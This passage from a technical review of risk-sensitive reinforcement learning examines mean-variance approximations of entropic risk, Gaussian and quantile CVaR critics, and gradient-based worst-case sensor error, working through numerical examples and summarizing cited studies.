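One reply to these examples is that real policies and motors are noisy, and averaging over noise makes the objective smooth. *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2024) shows that with Gaussian action noise, the average action value is smooth in the policy's chosen action even if the original function has no derivative anywhere. The average satisfies the heat equation, with noise variance in place of time. Nachum and colleagues' result linking noise variance to curvature is the same equation.

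The reply is correct, but the slope of the average can still change very quickly. If the action value has a range R, the slope of the average is at most about 0.4R/σ, and its curvature is at most about 0.5R/σ². On the ledge, the curvature reaches 266 at σ = 0.1 and 26,600 at σ = 0.01. At the policy's action, where the average has a slope of −5.9, the remainder bound with L = 266 exceeds the predicted change for any step longer than 0.045, which is less than half the noise's standard deviation of 0.1.

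An accurate slope for the mean does not guarantee an accurate variance either. The delta method with the averaged slope gives 5.9² × 0.01 = 0.35, and adding the curvature term raises it to 1.06, still far below 2.69. For Gaussian noise, the exact variance is an infinite sum of such terms, one for each derivative of the average. No term is negative, so stopping the sum early can only underestimate the risk.

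The amount of noise also matters in training. In the 2024 study, a simulated hopper learned to stand with noise of 0.05 or 0.5. It failed with 0.005, where the landscape was still too rough, and with 5, where the noise had averaged out the solution. A simulated quadrotor had to keep its two motors almost exactly balanced, so its best policy was a narrow spike in the landscape. Even when training started from that policy, performance collapsed after one round of updates and never recovered. Since training often reduces the policy's noise, it can gradually bring the roughness back. (Some methods apply Gaussian smoothing to the critic's training targets instead, as a later section explains.)

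Another reply is that real runs end. Wang and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that the objective is smooth if the run is finite and the dynamics are differentiable. Contacts often violate the second condition. When it does hold, the derivative exists but can be enormous. Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, bound how fast the return of a T-step run can change with the starting state:

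K_R((γK_f)ᵀ − 1) / (γK_f − 1)

Here K_R limits how fast the reward changes with the state, and K_f is the largest factor by which one step can increase a difference between states. With K_R = 1, γ = 0.99 and K_f = 1.1, the bound is about 57,000 for 100 steps and about 10³⁸ for 1,000 steps. Actual slopes may be much smaller, but bounds this large can't guarantee that a linearization is accurate for any step a robot could take.

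Rudd-Jones and colleagues get a much tighter bound on the return distribution when the environment is noisy. They measure changes in distributions with the Wasserstein distance, the average distance probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. If a change in the state moves the next-state distribution by at most K_P times the size of that change, and γK_P is below 1, then the return distribution moves by at most K_R/(1 − γK_P) times the size of the change. With K_P = 1 and the other values unchanged, this multiplier is 100 for runs of any length.

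If the environment is deterministic and fully observed, K_P equals K_f, so the better bound disappears exactly when γK_f exceeds 1. The researchers acknowledge that the bound implies the mean is smooth too, so it can't by itself explain why an agent should learn the whole distribution. They argue that learning the distribution helps by making training steadier. On two simple chaotic maps, a distributional method barely improved on an ordinary one. Its gains were clearer in two simulated fluid flows, where the agent could not suppress the chaos. But PPO reached the highest return on three of the four tasks and took about a fifth as long to converge. The researchers attribute this to smoothing by its random policy.

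A distributional critic can measure risk without a derivative in the action. Suppose the robot on the ledge learns 51 equally weighted quantiles, as Jabs and colleagues did, from runs that include its motor noise. If it learns them perfectly, the lowest is −10 and the other 50 are 1, which gives a mean of 0.78 and a variance of 2.3, close to the true 0.75 and 2.69. But the lowest quantile is at about the 1% level, so if the fall were rarer than that, all 51 quantiles would be 1 and the estimated variance would again be zero.

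## Replacing exponential utility by mean and variance

Many methods replace entropic risk with its second-order expansion in the risk-aversion parameter, which is the mean minus a multiple of the variance. A rare large loss makes this approximation inaccurate. A sharp drop in the action value does not, because the expansion is in the risk-aversion parameter rather than the action.

### Deriving the expansion

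The earlier definition of entropic risk used a negative β for caution. With b = −β, a larger b means more caution, and the formula becomes

−(1/b) log E[exp(−bG)]

Let m be the mean return and D = G − m the deviation from it. Taking m out of the exponential leaves m − (1/b) log E[exp(−bD)], where

exp(−bD) = 1 − bD + b²D²/2 − b³D³/6 + …

The average of D is zero and the average of D² is the variance σ². Write κ for the average of D³, the third moment. The average of the exponential is then 1 + b²σ²/2 − b³κ/6 + …, and since log(1 + x) ≈ x for small x,

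entropic risk = m − (b/2)σ² + (b²/6)κ − …

Mean-variance methods keep the first two terms, so the weight λ in the earlier formula E[G] − λVar(G) corresponds to b/2. When the largest losses lie further from the mean than the largest gains, κ is usually negative, and omitting its term makes the policy look safer than it is. If the returns are normally distributed, every term after the variance is zero and the approximation is exact for any b.

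### The robot on the stairs

Besides its mean of 8.9 and variance of 119.8, the delivery robot's return has a third moment of about −12,900.

| b | Exact entropic risk | Mean and variance | With the third moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 8.84 | 8.84 | 8.84 |
| 0.01 | 8.02 | 8.30 | 8.09 |
| 0.1 | −54.0 | 2.9 | −18.6 |
| 2 | −97.7 | −110.9 | −8,720 |

An error as small as the one at b = 0.01 can change which policy ranks higher. For b between about 0.0101 and 0.0150, the policy that always earns 8 scores higher than the robot under the exact objective but lower under the approximation.

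At b = 0.1, the approximation captures almost none of the danger of a fall. The exact formula weights a fall exp(11) times (about 60,000 times) as heavily as a successful run, but the second-order expansion of exp(11) is only 1 + 11 + 60.5 = 72.5. Adding more terms doesn't help, because the series for this return converges only when b is below about 0.051. At b = 0.1, the fourth term takes the estimate to −75 and the fifth takes it to −190.

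The expansion is accurate only when b times the spread of the returns is small. For the robot, this product is 1.1 at b = 0.01 and 11 at b = 0.1. A coin flip between −2.0 and 19.8 has the same mean and variance as the robot's return but a spread of only 21.9. At b = 0.1, the coin flip's exact entropic risk is 3.8, fairly close to the approximate 2.9. As b grows, the expansion fails first for returns with a rare large loss because, for a given variance, such a loss lies much further from the mean than either outcome of the coin flip.

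For the robot, the approximation is too high until b reaches about 1.8 and too low after that. At b = 2 it gives −110.9, which is below the worst possible return of −100.

### Penalties for good surprises

At b = 0.1, the approximation also gives 2.9 for the earlier policy that has the same mean and variance as the robot but earns 117.8 one time in a hundred and 7.8 otherwise. That policy's exact entropic risk is 7.9. A developer using the approximation would therefore choose a policy that always earns 3 over one that never earns less than 7.8.

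Raising any possible return improves the exact objective, but it can lower the mean-variance score. Slightly raising a return g that occurs with probability p changes that score at a rate of p(1 − b(g − m)), where m is the mean return. This rate is negative if g is more than 1/b above the mean. At b = 0.1, slightly improving any run whose return is more than 10 above the mean lowers the agent's score.

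### Reward scale, reward volatility and Gini deviation

In *An Alternative to Variance*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023) raise further objections. Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies the mean by 10 but the variance by 100, so the best policy can change unless the developer also divides b by 10. The training gradient contains squared returns, which makes it sensitive to large rewards. In a maze test, they raised the reward for reaching the goal from 20 to 40. Three methods that penalize return variance did worse, even though the safe route's return variance hadn't changed.

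Other methods penalize reward volatility, the variance of single-step rewards. Reward volatility gives an upper bound on the variance of the return, but penalizing it also penalizes rewards that differ in a completely predictable way. On the safe route through the maze, raising the goal reward from 10 to 20 increases reward volatility from 10 to 36.4, while the return variance stays at zero.

One such method, mean-variance policy iteration (MVPI), replaces each reward r with r − λr² + 2λry, where y is the current policy's average reward per step. If λ = 0.1 and the agent has so far earned −1 at every step, a goal reward of 20 becomes 20 − 40 − 4 = −24, so the agent learns to avoid the goal. In the experiment, MVPI found the safe route when the goal reward was 20 but not when it was 40.

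Luo and colleagues propose replacing variance with the Gini deviation, which is half the average difference between two independent runs:

½ E|G₁ − G₂|

The Gini deviation grows in proportion to the rewards, not to their square as the variance does. The mean minus the Gini deviation is the expected return of the worse of two runs, so it can never fall below the worst possible return. This difference is 7.8 for both the robot and the policy with the occasional windfall, so the Gini deviation does not distinguish good surprises from bad ones either.

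In a simulated lunar landing, where one side of the landing area gave a very noisy bonus, none of the variance-based methods learned to land reliably. The Gini method learned to land more often on the side without the bonus, with a return comparable to that of a method that ignores risk. However, it needs a batch of 10 to 50 complete runs for each update. MVPI also learned to avoid noisy regions in three simulated robot tasks.

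### Why the exact objective is hard to optimize

The most obvious difficulty is overflow. Ordinary 32-bit numbers can't hold exp(89), so the exponential for the robot's fall overflows once b is above about 0.89. The standard remedy is to subtract the largest exponent before exponentiating and add it back after taking the logarithm.

The gradient of exponential utility is still noisy when estimated from sampled runs, because each run's weight is proportional to exp(−bG). If a batch of 100 runs contains one fall, that run gets 99.8% of the total weight at b = 0.1, and the other 99 hardly affect the update.

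The estimate of exponential utility also varies widely between batches. At b = 0.1, a batch with one fall gives −54 and a batch with none gives 10. The average over many such batches is about −33, above the true value of −54. *Beyond Expectation* (Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues, 2026) shows that this bias is always optimistic for a cautious agent and shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n runs. The mean-variance estimate from the same batches varies much less and averages 3.0, close to its target of 2.9, but that target is 57 above the true exponential utility.

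The gradient of variance can also be hard to estimate, because, as Vijayan and Prashanth (2022) note in *A policy gradient approach for optimization of smooth risk measures*, the gradient of the average squared return involves the slope of the value function at every state. They compare pairs of slightly perturbed policies instead, and prove how quickly this method approaches a point where the gradient is nearly zero. The method avoids learning an exponential, but it requires running many perturbed policies or reweighting old data.

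### RAPTOR's two objectives

In *RAPTOR*, Patton, Gimelfarb and colleagues (2021) chose the mean-variance approximation because exponential utility can overflow. Their planner uses a differentiable model of the environment to simulate a batch of runs, computes the mean and variance of their returns, and backpropagates through both to improve either a fixed plan or a policy network. They tested it on navigation around a noisy zone, control of five connected reservoirs, and heating of five rooms.

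They also ran the exact objective, but only with very small values of b:

| Task | b with the exact objective | b with mean and variance |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| Reservoirs | 0.001 | 100 |
| Heating | 0.0001 | 40 |

The reductions in variance from the exact objective were not significant compared with those from the approximation. Since the values of b differ by factors of 100,000 to a million, the experiment doesn't show how closely the two objectives agree. Subtracting the largest exponent might have allowed a much larger b, but the gradient would still have been noisy.

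At b = 1,000, the expansion would be accurate only if the returns varied by much less than 0.001. The planner was therefore maximizing the mean minus 500 times the variance, which did not approximate entropic risk in any useful sense. It still worked well as a variance penalty. The navigation agent went around the noisy zone, giving up some average return for a much smaller spread.

On the reservoir and heating tasks, the cautious planners had a smaller spread and a higher average return than the risk-neutral ones. The risk-neutral planners were meant to maximize the average return, so they had probably not found the best policies. In the heating task, a room that gets too cold incurs a fixed penalty. The return jumps at that point, and the gradient of the average return misses the jump, as in the ball-throwing example. The gradient of the variance gives more weight to runs with unusual returns,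 including those with the penalty, which may have helped the cautious planner keep the rooms warm.

### Learning the exact objective

A critic for the exact objective usually learns the average of exp(−bG) by minimizing a squared error. Udovichenko, Croissant and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning with Itakura-Saito Loss*, show that for small errors this multiplies the ordinary squared error by exp(−2bV), where V is the predicted value. At b = 0.1, the same error counts 3.6 billion times as much in a state worth −100 as in a state worth 10. They propose the loss

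(exp(bδ) − bδ − 1) / b²

where δ is the prediction minus the target. This depends only on the error and not on the level of the value, and minimizing its average gives the exact entropic value. It outperformed the alternatives in tests that included trading problems with known solutions. Rare losses still make training noisy, though. Even when the critic correctly predicts −54 for the robot, exp(bδ) is about 100 after a fall and 0.002 after a success.

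In *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, Granados and Pacheco (2026) keep the squared error but have the network output the logarithm of the exponential. If x is the network's output and y is its target, the gradient contains the factor exp(x)(exp(x) − exp(y)). They factor the larger exponential out of the difference, which leaves a factor between −1 and 1, and then normalize and clip the exponential part across each batch. The actor follows the slope of the logarithm, so its update contains no exponential.

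On CartPole, a simple pole-balancing task, they tried b = −1, −0.1, 0.1 and 1, where negative values make the agent seek risk. Their method produced an optimal policy in all four settings, while learning the exponential directly did so in only one. They also added noisy rewards to certain regions of three simulated robot tasks. Their agent learned to avoid those regions and earned about as much reward as MVPI, but did better on the ant. It beat an earlier exact method on all three tasks.

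The noise in these robot tasks was Gaussian, so for a fixed time in the noisy region, the total noise is normally distributed and the mean-variance formula accounts for it exactly. The experiments therefore show that an agent can learn the exact objective on these tasks, but not that doing so protects better against rare large losses. Clipping might even weaken that protection, because a cautious agent's worst runs have the largest exponents. Granados and Pacheco warn that their remedies may not stabilize training in every setting.

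### Remainder bounds and the choice of b

Jonnalagadda and colleagues prove that the error of the mean-variance approximation is at most

b²S³/48

where S is the difference between the best and worst possible returns. For the robot, the bound is 2.8 at b = 0.01, where the actual error is 0.29, and 277 at b = 0.1, where the actual error is 57.

They also prove that the error is at most half the variance term whenever b ≤ 12σ²/S³. For the robot, this means b ≤ 0.0011. At that limit the variance term lowers the score by only 0.065, so a developer who stays within the guaranteed range gets almost no risk aversion. The limit can be even lower for long tasks, because S can be as large as the range of the rewards divided by 1 − γ.

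For practical use, they suggest setting b = ρ|m|/σ², with ρ between 0 and 1 for a cautious agent, and then checking the sizes of the third- and fourth-order terms. With ρ = 1, the robot's b is 0.074, and the approximation gives 4.5 while the exact objective is −38.4. The check would detect the problem, because the third-order term is 11.9, compared with 4.5 for the variance term. But the check works only if the data include a fall, and a batch of 100 runs can easily have none.

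Discounting also complicates the exact objective. In the usual definition, the effective risk aversion for a risk t steps ahead is bγᵗ. Jonnalagadda and colleagues instead use a recursion that keeps b fixed at every step, which treats later risks more cautiously than the usual definition does. The two definitions converge as b approaches zero.

Their algorithm does not cleanly test exponential utility, because its critic replaces the logarithm of the average exponential with a lower bound. According to their analysis, once the critic's model of the environment is accurate, the critic performs ordinary value learning with an extra term for the unpredictability of the next state, and the risk adjustment from the exponential disappears. If b is positive, the extra term becomes a bonus for unpredictability when converted to reward units.

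In a stock-trading test covering 2021 to 2023, the algorithm made 22% with b = 0.01, the setting that had performed best on validation data. The risk-neutral version lost 90%. A distributional method that optimizes CVaR did better than both, making 47% with a smaller maximum drawdown than the algorithm's (19.1% against 23.1%). Jonnalagadda and colleagues say they were trying to get broadly comparable results with a simpler critic and a single risk parameter, rather than to beat such methods.

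### A soft minimum over several reward signals

Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, apply the same formula to the training of language models. Here the spread is between different reward signals for one answer, not between runs. For each medical question, another model checks every answer against 5 to 17 criteria. A good average can hide a failure on one of them, such as completeness. After standardizing each criterion's scores across 16 answers to the same question, they combine an answer's M scores Zⱼ into a soft minimum:

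−(1/k) log((1/M) Σ exp(−kZⱼ))

The parameter k replaces b. At k = 0 the formula gives the mean, and as k grows it approaches the lowest score. For small k it is close to the mean minus k/2 times the variance across criteria. Montero and colleagues tested this variance penalty as a separate method.

The approximation fails here in the same two ways. Suppose an answer is the only one of the 16 to fail one of ten criteria, which gives it −3.87 on that criterion, and it scores 0.26 on each of the other nine. With k = 2, the soft minimum is −2.7, but the variance formula gives a milder −1.7. If the signs are reversed, so that the answer is the only one to pass that criterion, the soft minimum is −0.2, but the variance formula gives a harsher −1.4.

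The table shows average scores on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical questions, at the end of training with five random seeds.

| Model size (parameters) | Mean of the criteria | Variance penalty | Soft minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0.111 | 0.023 | 0.154 |
| 7 billion | 0.022 | 0.160 | 0.152 |
| 14 billion | 0.042 | 0.153 | 0.217 |

Exponential utility and the variance penalty performed about equally well on the 7-billion model, which Montero and colleagues had used to tune both. With the same settings, the variance penalty did worse than exponential utility on the other two models, and worse than the plain mean on the smallest. This may mean that the variance penalty is more sensitive to its settings. But the difference may come partly from the schedule, because exponential utility's k rose from 0.5 to 2 during training, while the variance penalty had the strength of k = 2 from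 the start. The scores also varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.080 for the variance penalty on the largest model.

A second experiment, on calling software tools, used only two reward signals, and all the methods reached similar accuracy. Two scores are always equally far from their mean, so the third-order term is zero, which removes one source of error in the approximation.

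### When the approximation is the better choice

The mean-variance formula suits tasks where the return is the sum of many small, roughly independent effects, because such returns are close to normally distributed. It is also reasonable when b times the spread is well below 1, or when the developer cares about variability itself, as in process control, so that variance is the objective and not an approximation. When there are few runs to learn from, the benefit of the formula's steadier gradient can outweigh a moderate error.

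A quick test is to divide the third-order term by the variance term, which gives b|κ|/(3σ²). For the robot, this ratio is 0.36 at b = 0.01 and 3.6 at b = 0.1. The developer can also compute both objectives from the same batch, subtracting the largest exponent to avoid overflow. A large gap between them means the approximation is unsafe at that b. If the batch contains no falls, however, both objectives equal 10, so the comparison shows no gap.

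## Tail risk computed from a mean and a variance

A developer can also use a mean and a variance to estimate CVaR for the worst fraction α of runs. If the returns are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation σ, then exactly

CVaR = m − σφ(z)/α

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution, and z is its α-quantile. The factor φ(z)/α is 2.06 for the worst 5% and 2.67 for the worst 1%.

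The Gaussian formula uses only the mean and variance of the return. Unlike a Taylor expansion, it has no remainder that shrinks with the step size. Dividing every return by 100 makes the mean-variance approximation of entropic risk more accurate at a fixed b, but leaves the percentage error of the Gaussian formula unchanged. The two methods fail in similar circumstances because both treat a rare disaster the same as ordinary variability with the same variance.

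### The robot's worst runs

The delivery robot's return has a mean of 8.9 and a standard deviation of 10.9. The last column of the table gives the lowest CVaR that any distribution with this mean and variance could have.

| Worst fraction | Gaussian formula | True CVaR | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | 7.8 | −2.0 |
| 10% | −10.3 | −1.0 | −23.9 |
| 5% | −13.7 | −12.0 | −38.8 |
| 2% | −17.6 | −45.0 | −67.7 |
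| 1% | −20.3 | −100.0 | −100.0 |

The fairly close match at 5% is a coincidence. The formula overstates the tail risk for larger fractions and greatly understates it for smaller ones, and the two curves cross at about 4.6%.

When a return has only two possible values, whether the formula understates or overstates the danger depends on the probability of the bad outcome, not on how bad it is. For the worst 5%, the formula understates the danger if that probability is between about 1.2% and 19%, and overstates it otherwise. The robot's 1% chance of falling is just below this range, so the formula overstates the danger. The formula also gives −13.7 for the policy that earns 117.8 one time in a hundred and 7.8 otherwise, although that policy never earns less than 7.8.

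The lowest possible CVaR requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. If the worst fraction α averages d below the mean, the remaining runs must average αd/(1 − α) above it, so the variance is at least αd²/(1 − α). Therefore

CVaR ≥ m − σ√((1 − α)/α)

A developer who knows only the mean and variance could use this bound instead of the Gaussian formula. If the mean and variance are correct, the bound never understates the risk, but it can be very conservative, as the −38.8 at 5% shows.

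### Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic

*WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) applied the Gaussian formula to a cost limit. The paper uses an example to show why limiting expected cost can be inadequate. An agent moves with probability 0.9 at each of two steps, and each move has a cost of 1. Its expected cost is 1.8, which satisfies a limit of 1.95, but 81% of runs have a cost of 2 and exceed the limit.

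Their algorithm, Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic, adds a safety critic made of two networks, one for the mean Q_C of the discounted future cost and one for its variance V_C. High costs are bad, so the formula adds the second term:

CVaR = Q_C + √V_C φ(z)/α

The algorithm enforces the limit on this quantity through a multiplier. The variance network learns from single steps, much as an ordinary critic does. If the current step's cost is fixed by the state and action, the variance satisfies

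V_C(s, a) = γ²(E[V_C(s′, a′)] + Var(Q_C(s′, a′)))

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. Yang and colleagues chose the formula because estimating CVaR by sampling long runs would be too expensive.

The algorithm was tested on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal while avoiding a hazard, with a cost limit of 15. The results come from 300 test runs over three seeds.

| Quantity limited in training | Mean cost | Cost in worst 50% | Cost in worst 10% | Return |
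|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 14.3 | 28.6 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| CVaR, worst 90% | 4.2 | 8.4 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| CVaR, worst 50% | 1.8 | 3.6 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 1.4 | 2.9 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

Each version of WCSAC satisfied its own limit, although the costs were far from normally distributed. With the limit on the mean, for example, the worst tenth of runs accounts for 14.2 of the mean cost of 14.3. If a run costs L one time in ten and nothing otherwise, the Gaussian formula overestimates the mean cost of the worst half of runs (0.34L instead of 0.2L) and underestimates that of the worst tenth (0.63L instead of L). This may help explain why WCSAC was much too cautious with a limit on the worst half (3.6 against a limit of 15) but came close to its limit on the worst tenth.

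### Replacing the two moments with quantiles

The same group then gave WCSAC a critic that learns quantiles, in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022). The critic takes a fraction between 0 and 1 as an extra input and outputs the corresponding quantile of the cost. Averaging its outputs for random fractions in the upper tail gives CVaR without assuming a shape for the cost distribution.

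The two critics were compared in a toy game about spies, where riskier missions bring more information but leave more traces, which count as the cost. In one version every spy completes 100 missions, so the total cost is close to normally distributed, and both critics kept the worst 10% of runs within the limit. In the other version, spies who gather too little information retire after five missions, so the cost distribution has two separate peaks. There, only the quantile critic stayed within the limit. The Gaussian critic was safe only when the limit applied to the worst 70% or more of runs.

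The researchers also tested both critics on two Safety Gym tasks, one in which a point robot had to reach goals and one in which a car had to press the right buttons. They used a cost limit of 25, 10 seeds and 1,000 test runs.

| Critic and quantity limited | Point: return | Point: mean cost | Point: worst half | Car: return | Car: mean cost | Car: worst half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, mean | 23.1 | 40.4 | 61.2 | 11.5 | 65.0 | 80.9 |
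| Quantile, mean | 15.5 | 23.4 | 28.7 | 1.4 | 24.0 | 32.3 |
| Gaussian, worst half | 19.5 | 37.2 | 38.3 | 7.1 | 58.5 | 63.0 |
| Quantile, worst half | 9.2 | 20.8 | 22.6 | 0.6 | 16.0 | 20.1 |

When the limit applied to the worst half of runs, replacing the Gaussian critic with a quantile critic reduced the cost of those runs from 38.3 to 22.6 for the point robot and from 63.0 to 20.1 for the car. But returns fell by more than half for the point robot and by about 90% for the car. On a simpler task with one hazard, both critics met the limit, and the Gaussian critic achieved higher returns.

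The bell-curve assumption can't explain all of the Gaussian critic's failures. When the limit applies to the mean, the second term of the formula is zero, so the shape of the distribution doesn't matter. The mean cost still reached 40.4 in that case. Even with the limit on the worst half, the mean was well above 25, so a critic with an accurate mean would have registered the violation. Yang and colleagues found that the multiplier had settled at a small value, as if the policy were safe. They suggest that quantile learning may improve exploration and reduce overfitting. Much of its benefit here may therefore come from a better estimate of the mean.

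One remedy is to adjust the multiplier using costs measured over whole runs. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026) do this in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, using the measured CVaR alongside a quantile critic. Their method had the lowest cost on 7 of 10 tasks, with competitive returns. However, some loss of reward is hard to avoid because a more risk-averse limit leaves fewer policies to choose from, as *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out.

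### BCPPO and disagreement between critics

*BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, August 2026) also uses a Gaussian tail formula, but applies it to the predictions of five critics, each trained to predict the expected cost. The method starts the critics from different random weights and, for each critic, leaves out a random 20% of the samples in every training batch. It treats their five predictions for an action as draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ.

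It then uses Louis Bachelier's 1900 option-pricing formula to calculate the expected amount by which such a draw exceeds a threshold. The threshold is μ plus a fixed multiple of σ, so μ cancels out. With the default settings, the penalty is 0.0145σ before a further weight of 0.15, and the normal distribution affects only the constant 0.0145.

If all five critics correctly learned the expected cost of the robot's route, their estimates would match and the penalty would be almost zero, even though the robot has a 1% chance of falling. Hou and colleagues say that the penalty isn't meant to control hazards that the training data cover well. They also acknowledge that the Gaussian approximation can miss multimodal or heavy-tailed structure.

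The researchers ran seven methods on five tasks with five seeds each, for 175 training runs. They used an artificial cost that combined a small penalty for large actions with an occasional spike. No other method had both a higher average return and a lower average CVaR than BCPPO on any task. Compared with a version of PPO that learns 32 cost quantiles, BCPPO had a lower CVaR on the three navigation tasks but a higher one on the hopper and the ant. On the ant, BCPPO had a higher return and a lower CVaR than the researchers' own reproduction of WCSAC, but they can't tell whether the Gaussian formula, the reuse of old data or the settings caused WCSAC's poor result.

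The evidence for the penalty itself is weaker. The penalty affects the policy only when the multiplier on expected cost is positive, which happened in 14% of updates overall and 0.1% on the ant. In shorter runs without the penalty, CVaR fell from 0.41 to 0.36 on one navigation task and rose from 0.52 to 0.55 on another.

Each trained policy had only 20 test runs, so its estimated CVaR for the worst 5% is the result of its worst run. If the delivery robot were tested with 20 runs, the estimate would be 10 in 82% of cases and −100 in the rest, never close to the true −12.

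### A safe centre and a risky ring

A quantile critic can identify a dangerous group of actions, but the policy must also be able to avoid that group without choosing worse actions. *RAMAC* (Fukazawa, Mundada and Soltani, 2026; first released in 2025) combines a quantile critic with a flexible diffusion policy for offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded actions. The policy learns to imitate the recorded actions while raising the CVaR that the critic predicts.

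The simplest test is a one-step task with two-dimensional actions. In the data, 80% of the actions lie on a ring and earn a reward of about 9, with a 5% chance of a penalty of 40. The other 20% lie near the centre and earn about 5. The ring has the higher mean reward, about 7, but its CVaR for the worst 10% of outcomes is about −11, compared with 4.5 for the centre.

Diffusion and flow policies (another flexible type) with a mean-only critic still chose either mostly the ring or both the ring and the centre. ORAAC, an earlier method, has a quantile critic but can only make limited corrections to imitated actions, and it put many actions in the gap between the ring and the centre, where there were almost no data. RAMAC concentrated on the centre. A flexible policy can therefore represent the safe option without choosing it, and a detailed return distribution doesn't guarantee that the policy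 can reach that option without also choosing actions in the gap.

The test doesn't show that quantiles are better than a mean and a variance, because the Gaussian formula also ranks the centre above the ring, which it scores at about −8. Fukazawa and colleagues did not test a mean-variance objective.

They also tested RAMAC on recorded runs of simulated robots from the standard D4RL collection, after adding rare penalties for high speed or a tilted torso. In the table below, "expert" means a mixture of medium and expert runs, and "replay" means data saved while a medium policy was training. Each cell shows the mean return followed by the CVaR for the worst 10%, from 50 test runs over five seeds.

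| Data | RAMAC with diffusion | Flow policy, mean-only critic | ORAAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, expert | 917 / 805 | 844 / 754 | 796 / 743 |
| Walker, expert | 1,709 / 573 | 1,309 / 468 | 970 / 359 |
| Hopper, expert | 1,278 / 801 | 341 / −9 | 714 / 375 |
| HalfCheetah, replay | 526 / 279 | 434 / 225 | 19 / −34 |
| Walker, replay | 616 / 145 | 411 / 5 | 127 / −204 |
| Hopper, replay | 386 / −8 | 373 / −62 | −18 / −129 |

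RAMAC had the best mean and CVaR on all six datasets in one evaluation. In a second evaluation, which used a fixed training checkpoint for every method and runs of up to 1,000 steps, the diffusion version had the best CVaR on only two datasets, and the flow policy with a mean-only critic beat it on three.

Removing parts of the objective gives clearer evidence that the critic matters. On the walker's replay data, imitation alone had a slightly higher mean return than the full method (617 against 586) but a much worse CVaR (−96 against 128). Maximizing CVaR without imitation gave a mean return of −14, and 63% of the actions were unlike those in the data. The critic's predictions are unreliable for such actions.

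### Few runs in the tail

The main drawback of learning the tail directly is that most runs contain little information about it. Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, point out that the standard sampled gradient of CVaR for the worst 5% discards 95% of the runs. The gradient weights each remaining run by how far its return is below the 5% quantile, so it can vanish if the tail is flat. In the delivery robot's worst 1% of runs, for example, the quantile and every return are −100, so even the runs where the robot falls get zero weight.

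Mead and colleagues keep every run but cap its return. They prove that maximizing the average capped return also maximizes CVaR if the cap equals the α-quantile of returns under the policy with the best CVaR. In the example of the robot and the policy that always earns 8, the right cap for the worst 5% is 8. The robot's capped average is then 0.99 × 8 − 1 = 6.9, which is below the steady policy's 8. In practice the cap is unknown, so the algorithm estimates it from recent batches. The method consistently beat the baselines in their tests.

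A quantile critic can use all the data but, as in the ledge example, it misses a fall that is rarer than its lowest quantile level. Fukazawa and colleagues evaluate their critic at 16 or 32 evenly spaced levels. With 32, the lowest is the 1.6% quantile, which is 10 for the robot. Even a perfectly trained critic would then give a CVaR of 10 for the worst 10%, although the true value is −1. The Gaussian formula gives −10.3, which is much too low but does reflect the fall. Placing more levels in the tail would solve this, as long as the training data include falls.

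## Worst-case sensor error from one critic gradient

Tail risk depends on probabilities. A developer who knows only the maximum sensor error, such as 60 metres for a drone's GPS, can instead ask how low an error up to that size could push the value.

Zongo and colleagues estimate the worst-case sensor error with a single gradient of the critic. Their simulated drones follow two fixed routes, each about 10 km long, that cross at one point and later merge. At each one-second step, a drone speeds up by 5 knots, slows down by 5 knots or keeps its speed. It receives its own position, heading and speed, and those of up to five other drones within 500 metres. Every drone broadcasts the position its GPS reports, so all these positions may be wrong at once.

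### Deriving the worst observation

Write gᵢ for the slope of the critic's value V in reading i, and κᵢ for the largest possible error in that reading. To first order, errors δᵢ change the value by

g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …

Each reading has its own bound, so each term can be minimized separately. If the value rises with reading i, the worst error is −κᵢ, and if the value falls, it is +κᵢ. In both cases the term equals −κᵢ|gᵢ|. The worst observation therefore has the readings

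sᵢ − κᵢ sign(gᵢ)

and the worst value is approximately

V(s) − (κ₁|g₁| + κ₂|g₂| + …)

With slopes of 0.02 and −0.01 per metre and bounds of 60 metres, the value falls by 1.2 + 0.6 = 1.8.

This formula adds up absolute values, while the delta method adds up squares, so the worst-case fall grows faster with the number of readings than the standard deviation does. Six drones have 24 readings of position, heading and speed. If all 24 matter equally, the worst-case fall is 24 times that for one reading, but the standard deviation from independent errors is only 4.9 times as large.

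A linear function reaches its minimum at a corner of the box of possible errors, and a box with 24 readings has about 17 million corners. If the critic is linear across the box, the formula finds the right corner with one backward pass instead of evaluating the critic at every corner.

By the earlier remainder bound, the estimate differs from the critic's true minimum by at most

(L/2)(κ₁² + κ₂² + …)

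Zongo and colleagues describe the estimate as accurate for sufficiently small errors. However, their network uses leaky ReLU, which is piecewise linear, so there may be no finite L. They therefore need their substitute bound, which is the largest change in slope times the size of the step.

### Errors of 60 metres and a penalty at 100

The drones' reward includes a penalty that depends on the distance to each neighbour. As a neighbour approaches from 500 metres to 100, the penalty rises from 0 to 0.08, or 0.0002 per metre. At 100 metres, which counts as a near mid-air collision, it jumps by 1.

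Each drone's position can be off by 60 metres on each axis, so the distance between two drones along an axis can be off by 120 metres. For any two drones less than 220 metres apart, the possible distances therefore fall on both sides of the jump.

Suppose the value consisted only of this penalty for one pair of drones, 150 metres apart on an east-west line. Based on the slope, an error that makes them appear 120 metres closer should lower the value by 120 × 0.0002 = 0.024. In fact, the drones would appear 30 metres apart, and the value would fall by 1.024.

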